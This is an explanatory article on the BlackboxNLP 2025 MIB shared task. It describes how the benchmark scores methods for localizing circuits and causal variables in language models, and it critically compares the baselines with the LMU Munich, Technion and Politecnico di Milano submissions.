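# The MIB shared task at BlackboxNLP 2025: comparing methods for localizing circuits and causal variables in language models

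## The benchmark behind the shared task and the rules of the contest

The MIB shared task was an open contest in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal parts. BlackboxNLP, a yearly workshop on interpreting language-processing networks, ran the contest in 2025 and met that November in Suzhou, China, alongside EMNLP, a large conference on natural language processing. In a shared task, everyone works on the same problem with the same data. Here the problem was to find the parts of a language model that carry out a task or store a concept. The organisers scored each submission on examples that contestants were not supposed to see. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

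Researchers had been producing methods of this kind quickly, and it was hard to tell which ones worked better. Authors often compared a new method with older ones on tasks and measures they chose themselves. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger et al., 2025) calls such evaluations ad hoc and warns that their metrics may not produce insights that generalise. Earlier benchmarks compared methods within a single class or covered particular tasks and models. The 23 authors released MIB, short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, in April 2025. They fixed the data, models and metrics for everybody and opened a public leaderboard for each of two tracks. The BlackboxNLP contest adopted both tracks.

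### Circuits, causal variables and patching

A competent language model continues the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". To do this, the model turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer has attention heads, which carry information from one position in the sentence to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that transforms the vector at each position. Heads and MLPs add their output to a running vector that later components take as input. An edge is a connection from one component's output to another's input.

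A circuit is a subgraph of these components and edges that accounts for the model's behaviour on one task. For the sentence about the apple, it might contain a few heads that detect the second "John", a few that copy the other name to the end of the sentence, and the edges between them. If the circuit is right, the rest of the model hardly matters for this task. The circuit localization track compared methods for finding circuits.

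The causal variable localization track started from a hypothesis about the algorithm a model uses, such as that it first identifies which name occurs twice and then outputs the other one. "The repeated name" is then a causal variable, and its value in the example is John. In an addition problem, the carried 1 is another causal variable. A method in this track had to find where in the model's hidden vectors the variable's value is encoded.

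Both tracks test a proposed location by intervening on the model while it runs. Each prompt is paired with a fixed counterfactual input, which differs from it in a chosen respect. For the running example, this could be "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to", where the right answer is John. In activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on the counterfactual input and records the activations, which are the values that the model's components take. The experimenter then runs the model on the original prompt and overwrites some of its activations with the recorded ones. One can also overwrite an activation with zeros or noise, but Mueller and colleagues cite earlier work that argues for using a counterfactual input because the component then takes only values that it actually produces on some text.

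In the circuit track, the organisers patch everything outside the circuit, so those components behave as if Mary had given the apple and push the model towards "John". If the circuit is sufficient for the task, the model should still answer "Mary". In the causal variable track, they patch only the features that supposedly hold the variable, here the repeated name. The input still has John giving the apple, but the stored name is now Mary. If the features do hold that variable, the model should switch its answer to "John".

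The partner prompt largely determines what the task tests. If the partner replaced a name with a random one, the task would test whether the model prefers Mary to an unrelated name. This is a different skill from telling Mary and John apart, and it might involve different components. If every team chose its own partners, their scores would not be comparable even on the same sentences, so MIB fixes the partner for every training, validation and test example. In the multiple-choice tasks, some partners change the order of the answers or the letters that label them.

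### The tasks and the data

The first task, indirect object identification (IOI), consists of sentences like the one about the apple. The arithmetic task consists of additions and subtractions with operands of up to two digits, such as "What is the sum of 13 and 25?", in six wordings. Mueller and colleagues chose these two tasks because interpretability researchers had already studied them at length. They also chose two less-studied tasks, reasoning that researchers who keep using the same tasks may only be getting better at those tasks.

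The multiple-choice question answering (MCQA) task uses deliberately trivial questions. A prompt states that a box is brown, asks what colour the box is, and offers four colours labelled A to D. The model needs no outside knowledge and only has to match the answer to its letter. The AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) uses the same four-choice format for grade-school science questions. MIB treats its Easy and Challenge parts separately because models do much better on Easy. The causal variable track adds a fifth task, RAVEL, with prompts about cities such as "Paris is on the continent of". A method has to separate a city's country, continent and language inside the model, so that it can change one without changing the others.

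Contestants found their circuits or variables on the training examples and tuned their methods on the validation examples. They could check progress on a public test set, while the leaderboard used a private one. Arad and colleagues give these sizes:

| Task | Training | Validation | Public test | Private test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Addition | 34,400 | 4,920 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
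| Subtraction | 17,400 | 2,484 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| MCQA | 110 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| ARC Easy | 2,251 | 570 | 1,188 | 1,188 |
| ARC Challenge | 1,119 | 299 | 586 | 586 |
| RAVEL | 100,000 | 16,000 | 1,000 (one figure for both) | |

The private IOI set contains names and objects that appear in neither the public training set nor the public test set, so a method that relied on particular names would score lower on it.

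MCQA has only 50 private examples. A score computed as the share of correct cases can therefore change only in steps of two percentage points, and its standard error is about four points when the true value is 90%. Small differences between methods on MCQA are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

### The models

The benchmark uses four language models whose weights are public. GPT-2 Small, from 2019, has 117 million parameters and is a long-standing favourite of interpretability researchers. Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B are newer and have roughly half a billion, two billion and eight billion. (MIB's abstract counts five models. The fifth is a small network that the authors trained to contain a known IOI circuit, so that they could compare a method's edges with the true ones.)

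There is little sense in looking for the mechanism behind a skill that a model lacks. Arad and colleagues followed the MIB authors in concentrating on pairs of model and task where the model gets at least 75% of the answers right. Mueller and colleagues measured these accuracies, in per cent, on the public test sets, taking the model's most probable continuation as its answer:

| Model | IOI | MCQA | Addition | Subtraction | ARC Easy | ARC Challenge |
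|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 92 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 99 | 100 | 37 | 29 | 73 | 58 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 83 | 100 | 65 | 43 | 79 | 59 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 71 | 92 | 96 | 88 | 93 | 79 |

GPT-2 Small qualifies only on IOI, and only Llama can do the arithmetic. The published results include two model-task pairs that fall below the threshold on these figures: Llama on IOI (71%) and Gemma on addition (65%), which appears in the causal variable track. Mueller and colleagues also scored the models by ranked choice, which compares candidate answers with one another instead of requiring the exact continuation. The two pairs presumably qualified that way. The circuit track has eleven pairs if addition and subtraction count as one task.

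### Dates and rules

BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025), the call for submissions, went out on 14 May. Teams had eleven weeks to run experiments before results were due on 1 August, and could submit to the leaderboard twice a week. A technical report of at most four pages was due a week after the results.

The date of the workshop is less clear. The call and the workshop's home page list 10 November, but the page header of one contest report in the proceedings, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* by Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), lists 9 November. The workshop was probably on the 9th, because the proceedings came out after the announcements and LINGUIST List's *The 2025 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing* (2025) lists EMNLP for 5–9 November, although that notice left the workshop dates open.

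Contestants uploaded their circuits or trained maps to Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, and the organisers ran the private test. For the circuit track, a team supplied one folder per pair of model and task. The folder could hold a single file with an importance score for every component or edge. The organisers then kept the highest-scoring ones at each of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model. Alternatively, it could hold nine files, one per size, that marked each component or edge as in or out of the circuit. The organisers needed several sizes because both circuit metrics, CPR and CMD, summarise performance across the whole range.

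A causal variable submission included at least a featurizer (an invertible map that re-expresses a hidden vector in new coordinates), its inverse, and the indices of the coordinates that hold the variable. Teams added code if the benchmark's software did not support their type of featurizer, or if the relevant position in the text varied from prompt to prompt.

According to the home page of BlackboxNLP (2025), a circuit submission had to cover at least two models and two tasks, while the causal variable track had no such minimum. To enter the final ranking, however, a submission to either track needed results on the three settings that needed the least compute, which were GPT-2 on IOI, Qwen-2.5 on IOI and Qwen-2.5 on MCQA. The workshop organisers and the creators of MIB would judge novelty as well as effectiveness, and wider coverage would strengthen a high-scoring entry.

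Two of the three circuit teams submitted results only on those three pairs, so all three teams can be compared only on the two smallest models. One of the three comparisons depends on the 50 private MCQA examples. The only team in the causal variable track submitted nothing for IOI, so under a strict reading of the rule its entry did not qualify for the ranking.

### Who took part

Four teams entered a total of ten methods. Three teams submitted eight methods for localizing circuits, and the fourth submitted two for localizing causal variables. The eight seem to include each team's variants: three ways of combining existing methods, three techniques for choosing edges, and two versions of a method that scores whole paths through the network.

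The four teams had 21 members in total and were in effect three groups, because two of the teams were nearly identical. Mondorf and colleagues, of LMU Munich, entered the circuit track, and Lea Hirlimann's team, also at LMU Munich, entered the causal variable track. Their two reports list nine authors each, eight of them in common. Nicolò Brunello and three co-authors made up another circuit team.

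The remaining circuit team, from the Technion in Israel, had seven members. Two of them, Dana Arad and Yonatan Belinkov, co-organised the workshop, co-wrote the findings report, and belonged to the group that ran and judged the contest. They had also helped build MIB, as had their teammates Yaniv Nikankin and Anja Reusch, so all four already knew its data and baselines. There is no sign that the team used the private examples, but these ties make its scores weaker evidence than an outsider's that a newcomer to MIB could improve on the baselines.

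BlackboxNLP's *Accepted Papers* lists four shared task papers: the findings report and the three circuit reports. It omits the causal variable team's report, although the organisers had promised to publish shared task submissions in the proceedings.

### After the contest

The organisers kept the leaderboard open for both tracks, so later methods could face the same private test.

BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2026) announced a special track on reproducibility and reliability for the next workshop, the ninth, in Budapest in October 2026. The call cites work in which popular analysis methods gave plausible-looking explanations even of randomly initialised networks, which have learned nothing to explain. It invited papers of up to six pages that repeat an established result with proper controls, such as random baselines, and report the size of the effect. For an accompanying Reproducibility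 Challenge, BlackboxNLP (2026) suggested that participants strengthen a paper's baselines, remove parts of its method to see which ones matter, try it on other models and tasks, or change its measure of success. The call also welcomed negative results.

The 2026 BlackboxNLP announcements do not include a second round of MIB or any other shared task. The 2025 workshop had advertised the contest near the top of its general call for papers. Six of the seven 2025 organisers returned for 2026, including Arad, Belinkov and Aaron Mueller, the first author of MIB.

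## How circuits are scored, and which methods led before the contest

### Faithfulness

Scoring in the circuit track starts from faithfulness, the share of the full model's task behaviour that a circuit reproduces. The measure of behaviour is the logit difference. A logit is the raw score that a language model assigns to a possible next word before it converts the scores into probabilities. The logit difference, m, is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the answer that would be right for the counterfactual input. Mueller and colleagues measure it for the full model N, for the circuit C with everything outside it patched, and for the empty circuit ∅, where they patch every component. Faithfulness is then

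f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Suppose the full model's logit for "Mary" is 4 higher than its logit for "John", and patching everything changes this difference to −4. A circuit with a logit difference of 2 recovers 6 of the 8 points in between, so f = 0.75. A circuit with a logit difference of 8, larger than the full model's, has f = 12/8 = 1.5. This can happen because some components lower the logit difference and the circuit leaves them out.

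For IOI, the track uses a counterfactual in which a third person gives the apple ("Bob gave an apple to"), rather than the name swap used here to keep the arithmetic simple. Neither Mary nor John is the more likely answer to that prompt, so the empty circuit should have a logit difference near 0.

Faithfulness is an average over prompts, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that such averages can hide failures on individual inputs. In the example above, a circuit that scores 8 on half of the prompts and 0 on the other half averages 4, so its faithfulness is a perfect 1 even though it does not match the model on any prompt.

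### CPR and CMD

According to Mueller and colleagues, researchers had been using faithfulness for two purposes, often without separating them. Some wanted the components that help the model do the task. Others wanted every component with a strong effect, including those that make the answer worse. The benchmark has one score for each purpose. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and the circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and the line at 1:

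CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

Here k is the proportion of the model's edges that the circuit Cₖ contains.

CPR measures how well a method finds components that help. It ranks the circuit with f = 1.5 above even a perfect copy of the model because it rewards overshooting. CMD measures how closely the circuits reproduce the model's behavior, including its mistakes. It ranks the circuit with f = 0.75 above the one with f = 1.5, because the first is 0.25 away from the model and the second is 0.5 away. *Query Circuits* (2025) describes CMD as symmetric around the model's performance, so f = 0.75 and f = 1.25 receive the same penalty.

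Mueller and colleagues also build different circuits for the two metrics. For CPR they keep the edges with the highest scores, and for CMD those with the largest absolute scores, which lets strongly harmful edges in. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that a method that correctly identifies harmful components puts them into the circuit, which lowers f and worsens the method's CMD. This is a drawback at small sizes, where harmful edges may enter before the helpful ones that they counteract. But the ranking by absolute value causes the problem more than CMD itself, which depends only on how the finished circuits behave. A contestant who uploads nine ready-made circuits can choose any mix of edges.

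CPR has no upper limit. The best baseline reaches 3.20 for Gemma on IOI, and because the complete model has f = 1 by definition, the smaller circuits must average nearly 4. To keep one high score from dominating the rest, the leaderboard also shows an average taken after a sigmoid function maps every score to the range from 0 to 1.

### Circuit size

The benchmark approximates the two areas with the trapezoidal rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the resulting areas. The points are the contestants' nine circuit sizes (0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the edges) and the full model at 100%. If f is 0.6 at 20% and 0.8 at 50%, the stretch between them contributes 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 to CPR.

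Some methods select edges. Others select whole components, or single numbers within a component's output vector, which Mueller and colleagues call neurons. To compare them all, they convert everything into a weighted edge count. A component counts as all of its outgoing edges, and a part of a component counts as the same fraction of each edge:

|C| = Σ |Nᵤ ∩ N_C| / |Nᵤ|, summed over all edges (u, v) in C

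Nᵤ is the set of neurons in component u, and N_C is the set of neurons in the circuit. If a component has 768 neurons and 100 outgoing edges, and the circuit keeps 192 of those neurons, the component counts as 25 edges. Dividing the total for all components by the number of possible edges gives k. GPT-2 Small has about 32,500 edges when the three inputs of each attention head count separately, so its smallest circuit can contain about 32 edges.

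Circuit size is measured on a linear axis, so large circuits affect the scores far more than small ones. Under the trapezoidal rule, f for the circuit with 50% of the edges has a weight of 0.4, while the four smallest sizes have a combined weight of 0.014. If a method's half-size circuit has f = 0.9 instead of 1, this worsens its CMD by 0.04. A method that needs 5% of the edges to match the model loses less than 0.03 to a rival that needs only 1%, even if its circuits below 5% recover nothing.

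The random baseline, in which Mueller and colleagues give every edge a random score, confirms this. If f stays at 0 up to half of the edges and then rises in a straight line to 1, the area under the curve is a triangle of 0.5 × 1 / 2 = 0.25. CPR is then 0.25 and CMD 0.75, which match the reported values for GPT-2 on IOI. A method therefore gets a CPR of 0.25 even if its edge scores are random, and no experiment has checked the interpolated line over the upper half of the axis.

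Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, criticise the linear axis because nearly every method has recovered the behaviour by the time a circuit holds half of the candidate components. They compare two faithfulness curves for one model and task, one that rises early and one that rises late and then overshoots. The late one scores better on both CPR and CMD. Their alternative, the circuit recognition score, uses a logarithmic axis to give small circuits more weight, which suits the usual aim of explaining a behaviour with few parts.

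### How the baselines score edges

Exact edge activation patching is the most direct baseline. It replaces the signal along one edge with its counterfactual value, leaves the other edges unchanged, and records the change in the logit difference, then repeats this for every edge. Each edge requires one forward pass (a run of the model from input to output), so one prompt in GPT-2 Small takes about 32,500 passes. Mueller and colleagues excluded any method that needed more than a week, and they report exact patching only for GPT-2 and Qwen.

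Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once. For an edge from component u to component v, the estimate is

(aᵤ − aᵤ′) · ∂m/∂aᵥ

where aᵤ and aᵤ′ are u's outputs on the original and the counterfactual prompt, aᵥ is v's input, and the gradient is the one on the original prompt. The formula multiplies the difference in the signal by the sensitivity of the logit difference to that signal. Nanda (2023), in *Attribution Patching*, puts the cost at two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes the gradients, however many patches one wants.

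The estimate is accurate only if the logit difference changes linearly between the two prompts. For example, the logit difference might rise one-for-one with a signal until the signal reaches 1, then stay flat. If the signal is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual, exact patching gives an effect of 1, but EAP estimates no effect because the slope at 2 is zero.

Integrated gradients (EAP-IG) reduce this error by averaging the slope over several points along the way. In the example, the slopes at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2 are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average, 0.4, times the difference of 2 gives 0.8, close to the true value. There are two versions:

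- EAP-IG-inputs blends only the input vectors of the two prompts and lets the model compute everything that follows. With Z blends it needs on the order of Z forward passes, and Mueller and colleagues used five.
- EAP-IG-activations blends the activations of each layer separately, which multiplies the cost by the number of layers. That makes about 60 passes for GPT-2 Small, with 12 layers, and 160 for Llama, with 32.

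Uniform gradient sampling (UGS) learns a mask that gives each edge a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the edge belongs to the circuit. At each training step, the method leaves an edge intact, patches it fully, or blends the two signals, with probabilities that depend on this number. Training keeps the partly patched model's predictions close to the original ones and penalizes larger circuits. Each step takes at least one forward and one backward pass, so total compute grows with the number of steps. Memory is a tighter limit than compute, because for the larger models UGS does not fit on an 80-gigabyte GPU even with one prompt at a time.

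Information flow routes (IFR) scores an edge from component u to component v by how closely u's output resembles v's input. A close resemblance suggests that u contributed much of that input. The method needs only one forward pass, with no patching and no counterfactual. The scores of the edges into a component always sum to 1, so picking the highest scores across the whole model does not work. Mueller and colleagues start at the output and keep adding the highest-scoring edge that connects to the circuit so far.

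NAP and NAP-IG, the node-level versions of EAP and EAP-IG, use the gradient at a component's own output and need about as many passes as the edge-level methods. They score single neurons rather than whole components, because even one whole component would exceed the smallest size limits.

### The results of spring 2025

Mueller and colleagues changed some figures between the April preprint and the version that appeared in July at ICML, a machine learning conference. Averaging the ICML version's public-test scores over all eleven pairs of model and task gives:

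| Method | Mean CMD (lower is better) | Mean CPR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.07 | 1.56 |
| EAP | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.09 | 1.30 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| NAP-IG | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| NAP | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| IFR | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| Random | 0.72 | 0.27 |

EAP-IG-inputs had the best average on both CPR and CMD. On CPR it beat plain EAP on all eleven model-task pairs. On CMD, where lower is better, its lead over EAP depends on one pair, Qwen on IOI, where EAP-IG-inputs scored 0.02 and EAP scored 0.15. Without that pair, EAP, which takes less compute, would be slightly ahead. EAP-IG-activations matched or beat EAP-IG-inputs on CMD for most pairs but did badly with Llama on science questions (0.30 on ARC Easy and 0.37 on ARC Challenge).

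The more expensive methods ran only on the smaller models. These are their scores on the three settings that the contest later made compulsory, with CMD first and CPR second:

| Method | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen, IOI | Qwen, MCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 / 2.30 | 0.49 / 1.21 | 0.36 / 0.85 |
| UGS | 0.03 / 0.97 | 0.03 / 0.98 | 0.20 / 1.17 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.08 / 1.16 |
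| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 / 1.82 | 0.01 / 1.63 | 0.05 / 0.77 |
| EAP | 0.03 / 1.20 | 0.15 / 0.26 | 0.07 / 0.85 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.29 / 0.29 | 0.18 / 0.71 | 0.21 / 0.29 |
| EAP with optimal ablation | 0.30 / 0.95 | 0.16 / 0.70 | 0.11 / 0.29 |

Exact patching scored best on GPT-2 but did far worse than its own approximations on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method is so slow. They also point out that it measures each edge alone, and these individual effects may not predict what happens when many edges change together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe an example in GPT-2's IOI circuit, where backup heads take over if the main heads that copy the name fail. Patching showed an effect of 0.14 for the main heads and 0.74 for the backups. When the researchers prevented later components from compensating, the effects were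 1.16 for the main heads and 0.60 for the backups. But exact patching did best on this same combination of model and task, so backups of this kind cannot be the whole explanation. UGS considers many edges at once, and it did not score best either. Its CPR stayed close to 1 on IOI because it is trained to match the model, which CMD rewards but CPR does not.

Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over the dataset. Optimal ablation uses a fixed vector trained to do as little damage as possible. By CMD, EAP with counterfactual activations beat EAP with mean ablation on all eleven model-task pairs. It also beat EAP with optimal ablation on GPT-2 and on the IOI and MCQA pairs for Qwen. By CPR there were exceptions, including Qwen on IOI. Mueller and colleagues expected counterfactuals to win because the evaluation also patches with counterfactuals, so the result is weak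 evidence that counterfactuals find the truer circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reviews earlier work that found faithfulness scores to be highly sensitive to small changes in how researchers ablate.

Mueller and colleagues attribute the poor results of node-level circuits to the many edges that each node brings with it, which keep these circuits from being as sparse. But in the findings table of Arad and colleagues, which includes the contest entries, the node-level method NAP-IG has the highest CPR on MCQA for both Llama (1.87) and Gemma (1.71). The linear size axis may help here, because poor results at small sizes lower the score only a little. NAP-IG did much worse on ARC Easy, which has a similar format, scoring 0.26 on Llama, the same as random circuits. MCQA also has only 50 test examples, and NAP-IG's CMD on MCQA for the same two models was a mediocre 0.33 and 0.29.

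Arad and colleagues label their tables as private-test results, but the baseline rows match the public-test figures in the ICML paper. The contest entries and baselines in the findings table may therefore have been scored on different examples. In the ICML paper's separate private-test results, NAP-IG still leads on the same two pairs, with 1.84 and 1.68. Most other scores are also similar to their public-test values, but for Llama on ARC Challenge the CPR of EAP-IG-inputs drops from 0.98 to 0.31.

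### A check against a known circuit

A faithful circuit may still lack components that matter, if other components can perform the task without them. Mueller and colleagues check for this with the benchmark's fifth model, the small network that contains a known IOI circuit. It has six layers with four attention heads each, and they trained it using the approach of an earlier benchmark, InterpBench. They measure AUROC, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen true edge above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives about 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

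When methods were scored against the true circuit, EAP-IG-activations did best, with 0.81. EAP scored 0.78 with mean ablation, 0.77 with optimal ablation and 0.73 with counterfactuals, so counterfactuals no longer had an advantage. EAP-IG-inputs, the overall winner on faithfulness, scored 0.71, no better than IFR and slightly below UGS at 0.74. Exact patching scored 0.28, worse than the random baseline at 0.44. The baseline's score suggests that gaps of a few hundredths mean little.

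One small model trained for one task is also a narrow test. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) measures how often faithfulness scores favour the candidate circuit that does worse on held-out behaviour. With one common faithfulness measure, this happened more often in ordinary pretrained models than in InterpBench models under all three ablation types tested. The tasks also differed between the two groups, so the artificial training may not be the only reason.

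## The three circuit localization submissions and their scores

Most circuit methods score every edge and then select some of them. The LMU Munich team combined the scores of existing methods. The Technion team kept the scores from EAP-IG but selected edges differently. A team from the Politecnico di Milano scored whole paths through the model instead of single edges.

### LMU Munich: combining existing methods

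Mondorf and colleagues suspected that the scoring methods are biased towards different parts of a model, and that combining them would be more reliable. Their parallel ensemble gives each edge the average of its scores from EAP, EAP-IG-inputs and EAP-IG-activations. All three estimate the effect of patching the edge, so the team treated their scores as comparable. Weighted averages, maximums and minimums did worse than the plain average. The team also tried IFR, but the results were clearly weaker than those of EAP-IG-inputs alone.

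The sequential ensemble uses EAP-IG-inputs as a head start for edge pruning, a slower method that Bhaskar and colleagues introduced in 2024. Like UGS, edge pruning learns a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for every edge. The team ran it as follows:

1. They ranked the edges within each layer by the absolute value of their EAP-IG score.
2. They turned the ranks into starting probabilities of keeping each edge, so that on average 10% of edges survived for GPT-2 and 5% for Qwen.
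3. They trained the mask for 1,000 steps.
4. They gave each mask value a sign, because the mask shows how much an edge matters but not whether it helps or hurts.

They either reused the sign from EAP-IG or set it by checking whether a small increase in the mask value would improve the circuit. They chose between these with a search on validation data that minimised CMD minus CPR, and used the mask check for GPT-2 and the EAP-IG sign for both Qwen settings. Good methods differ by tenths in CPR but by hundredths in CMD, so minimising this difference mostly favours high CPR.

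The hybrid ensemble averages all four sets of scores. Signed mask values lie between −1 and 1 while EAP scores are in logits, so equal weights need not mean equal influence. Mondorf and colleagues themselves call the equal weighting naive. These are their private-test scores, with CMD first and CPR second:

| Method | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen, IOI | Qwen, MCQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.73 | 0.05 / 1.15 | 0.03 / 1.59 |
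| Parallel | 0.02 / 2.11 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.07 / 0.79 | 0.04 / 1.59 |
| Sequential | 0.03 / 2.37 | 0.02 / 1.71 | 0.07 / 1.16 | 0.04 / 1.75 |
| Hybrid | 0.03 / 2.43 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.04 / 1.19 | 0.03 / 1.83 |

The hybrid raises average CPR from 1.59 to 1.83 and leaves average CMD at 0.03. About three quarters of the CPR gain comes from GPT-2. The gain of 0.04 on MCQA is weak evidence of improvement, since the parallel ensemble's CPR on that task fell from 0.99 on the 50 public examples to 0.79 on the 50 private ones. Averaging the three EAP variants did not improve overall CPR, so the hybrid's gain depends on edge pruning.

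### Technion: choosing edges more carefully

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Circuit Faithfulness via Better Edge Selection*, noticed that an edge's EAP-IG score can change sign with the sample of prompts. Over ten samples, 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 on IOI and 6.5% in Qwen on MCQA had both positive and negative scores. The team's first change was to filter out such edges by bootstrapping. They drew ten new datasets from the training data, with replacement, and scored every edge on each. They kept an edge only if the interval

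μ ± 1.96 · σ / √10

lay entirely on one side of a threshold, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its ten scores. This filter is more lenient than it looks. In a bootstrap, σ already estimates the uncertainty of the score, and dividing it by √10 makes the interval about three times too narrow. An edge with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 gets an interval from 0.38 to 1.62 and passes a threshold of zero, although roughly one resample in six would give it a negative score.

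For CMD, MIB ranks edges by the absolute value of their scores, which can fill a circuit with harmful edges. The team's second change was to set a minimum share of positive edges. With a budget of 100 edges and a minimum share of 0.6, the team first adds the 60 edges with the highest positive scores, then the 40 edges with the largest absolute scores among the rest.

The third change replaces the greedy search backwards from the output. Each step of that search is a local decision, so a strong edge behind a weak one may never get in. Integer linear programming (ILP) looks for the best circuit as a whole. Each edge e has a score a(e) and a variable xₑ that is 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 if not. A solver then maximises

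Σ a(e) · xₑ, subject to Σ xₑ ≤ k

where k is the edge budget. Further constraints require the input and output to be in the circuit, and every component in between to have at least one selected edge going in and one coming out. The minimum share of positive edges can be another constraint.

The team tested the changes on validation data in six settings:

| Score and method | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen, IOI | Gemma, IOI | Qwen, MCQA | Gemma, MCQA | Gemma, ARC Easy |
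|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMD, greedy | 0.041 | 0.025 | 0.056 | 0.140 | 0.123 | 0.042 |
| CMD, bootstrapping | 0.097 | 0.285 | 0.035 | 0.326 | 0.091 | 0.049 |
| CMD, minimum share | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.061 | 0.148 | 0.106 | 0.055 |
| CMD, ILP + minimum share | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.059 | 0.135 | 0.105 | 0.048 |
| CPR, greedy | 2.93 | 2.26 | 5.44 | 1.24 | 1.82 | 1.92 |
| CPR, bootstrapping | 3.19 | 2.62 | 5.61 | 1.25 | 1.91 | 1.98 |
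| CPR, ILP + bootstrapping | 3.18 | 2.59 | 5.44 | 1.35 | 1.93 | 2.01 |

Bootstrapping raises CPR in all six settings but worsens CMD in four, and on Qwen with IOI it makes CMD eleven times as large. This counts against the organisers' explanation of the team's CMD scores, which Arad and colleagues call especially strong. They suggest that removing inconsistent edges and mixing positive with high-magnitude edges regularises the circuit, making it behave more like the whole model. However, the bootstrapping filter improved CMD only for Gemma on IOI and MCQA. The team chose ILP with a minimum share for CMD and used bootstrapping only for CPR, although the findings paper lists all three techniques as one method. The minimum share has somewhat better support, since on its own it improved CMD in three settings.

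Combining the minimum share with ILP changed the result in only two of the six settings. Minimum shares of 60% to 90% gave the same CMD as ILP with no minimum, while shares of 30% to 50% gave a different CMD in five settings. But a circuit that meets a 90% minimum also meets a 30% minimum, so the lower minimums should not have changed the CMD either. The code probably differs from the published formula, unless several circuits tie for the best total score.

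On the public test set, the gains were small. ILP with a minimum share improved CMD in four of six settings, by at most 0.003, and worsened it for Gemma on IOI (from 0.066 to 0.076) and MCQA. ILP with bootstrapping improved CPR in four settings, most clearly for Qwen on IOI (from 2.27 to 2.51), but lowered it for Gemma on IOI (from 5.62 to 5.45) and ARC Easy. Nikankin and colleagues report that ILP was much better than the greedy algorithm at maximising the total edge score, but faithfulness hardly improved. They conclude that the edge scores are the weak point, which seems right, because even perfect selection produces a bad circuit when the edges are badly scored.

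The team's one clear failure on the leaderboard is Llama with MCQA, where its CMD is 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG-inputs and 0.74 for random scores. The team offers no explanation, since its validation experiments did not include Llama. Its CPR on the same pair is a respectable 1.22.

### Politecnico di Milano: scoring whole paths

Patching the edge from one MLP to the next changes the second MLP's output, and this change spreads to every later component. The edge's score therefore mixes the effects of many routes to the model's output. *IPE*, short for Isolating Path Effects (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025), measures the effect of one route at a time.

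Take a path that runs from the input embedding a through components b and c to the output. Let xᵦ be the normal input of b and fᵦ the function that b computes, and likewise for c. The method first calculates how a's message changes when the counterfactual prompt replaces the original, then passes only this change along the path:

Δa = a(counterfactual) − a(original)

Δb = fᵦ(xᵦ + Δa) − fᵦ(xᵦ)

Δc = f꜀(x꜀ + Δb) − f꜀(x꜀)

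Finally, it adds Δc to the vector the model computes its logits from and records how the prediction changes. Suppose b outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. If its normal input is 1 and Δa is −2, its input becomes −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so Δb is −1. The method adds this −1 to c's normal input, and no other component is affected. An alternative version deletes a's message instead of replacing it, so Δa is minus that message.

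The number of paths grows exponentially with the model's depth, so the team searched backwards from the output. They scored each partial path, extended it by one component if its effect exceeded a threshold, and dropped it otherwise. This assumes that extending a path never increases its effect. The assumption can fail if two extensions have large opposite effects that cancel in the partial path, and the search then discards both.

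MIB accepts scores for edges but not paths, so the team gave each edge the sum of the scores of all the paths that contain it. This discards much of the information the method was designed to collect.

Brunello and colleagues first compared their circuit for GPT-2 with the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues had worked out by hand. They recovered 97.5% of the nodes in the hand-derived circuit but only 47.6% of its edges. Extra components don't lower either figure, so a circuit that contained the entire model would score 100% on both.

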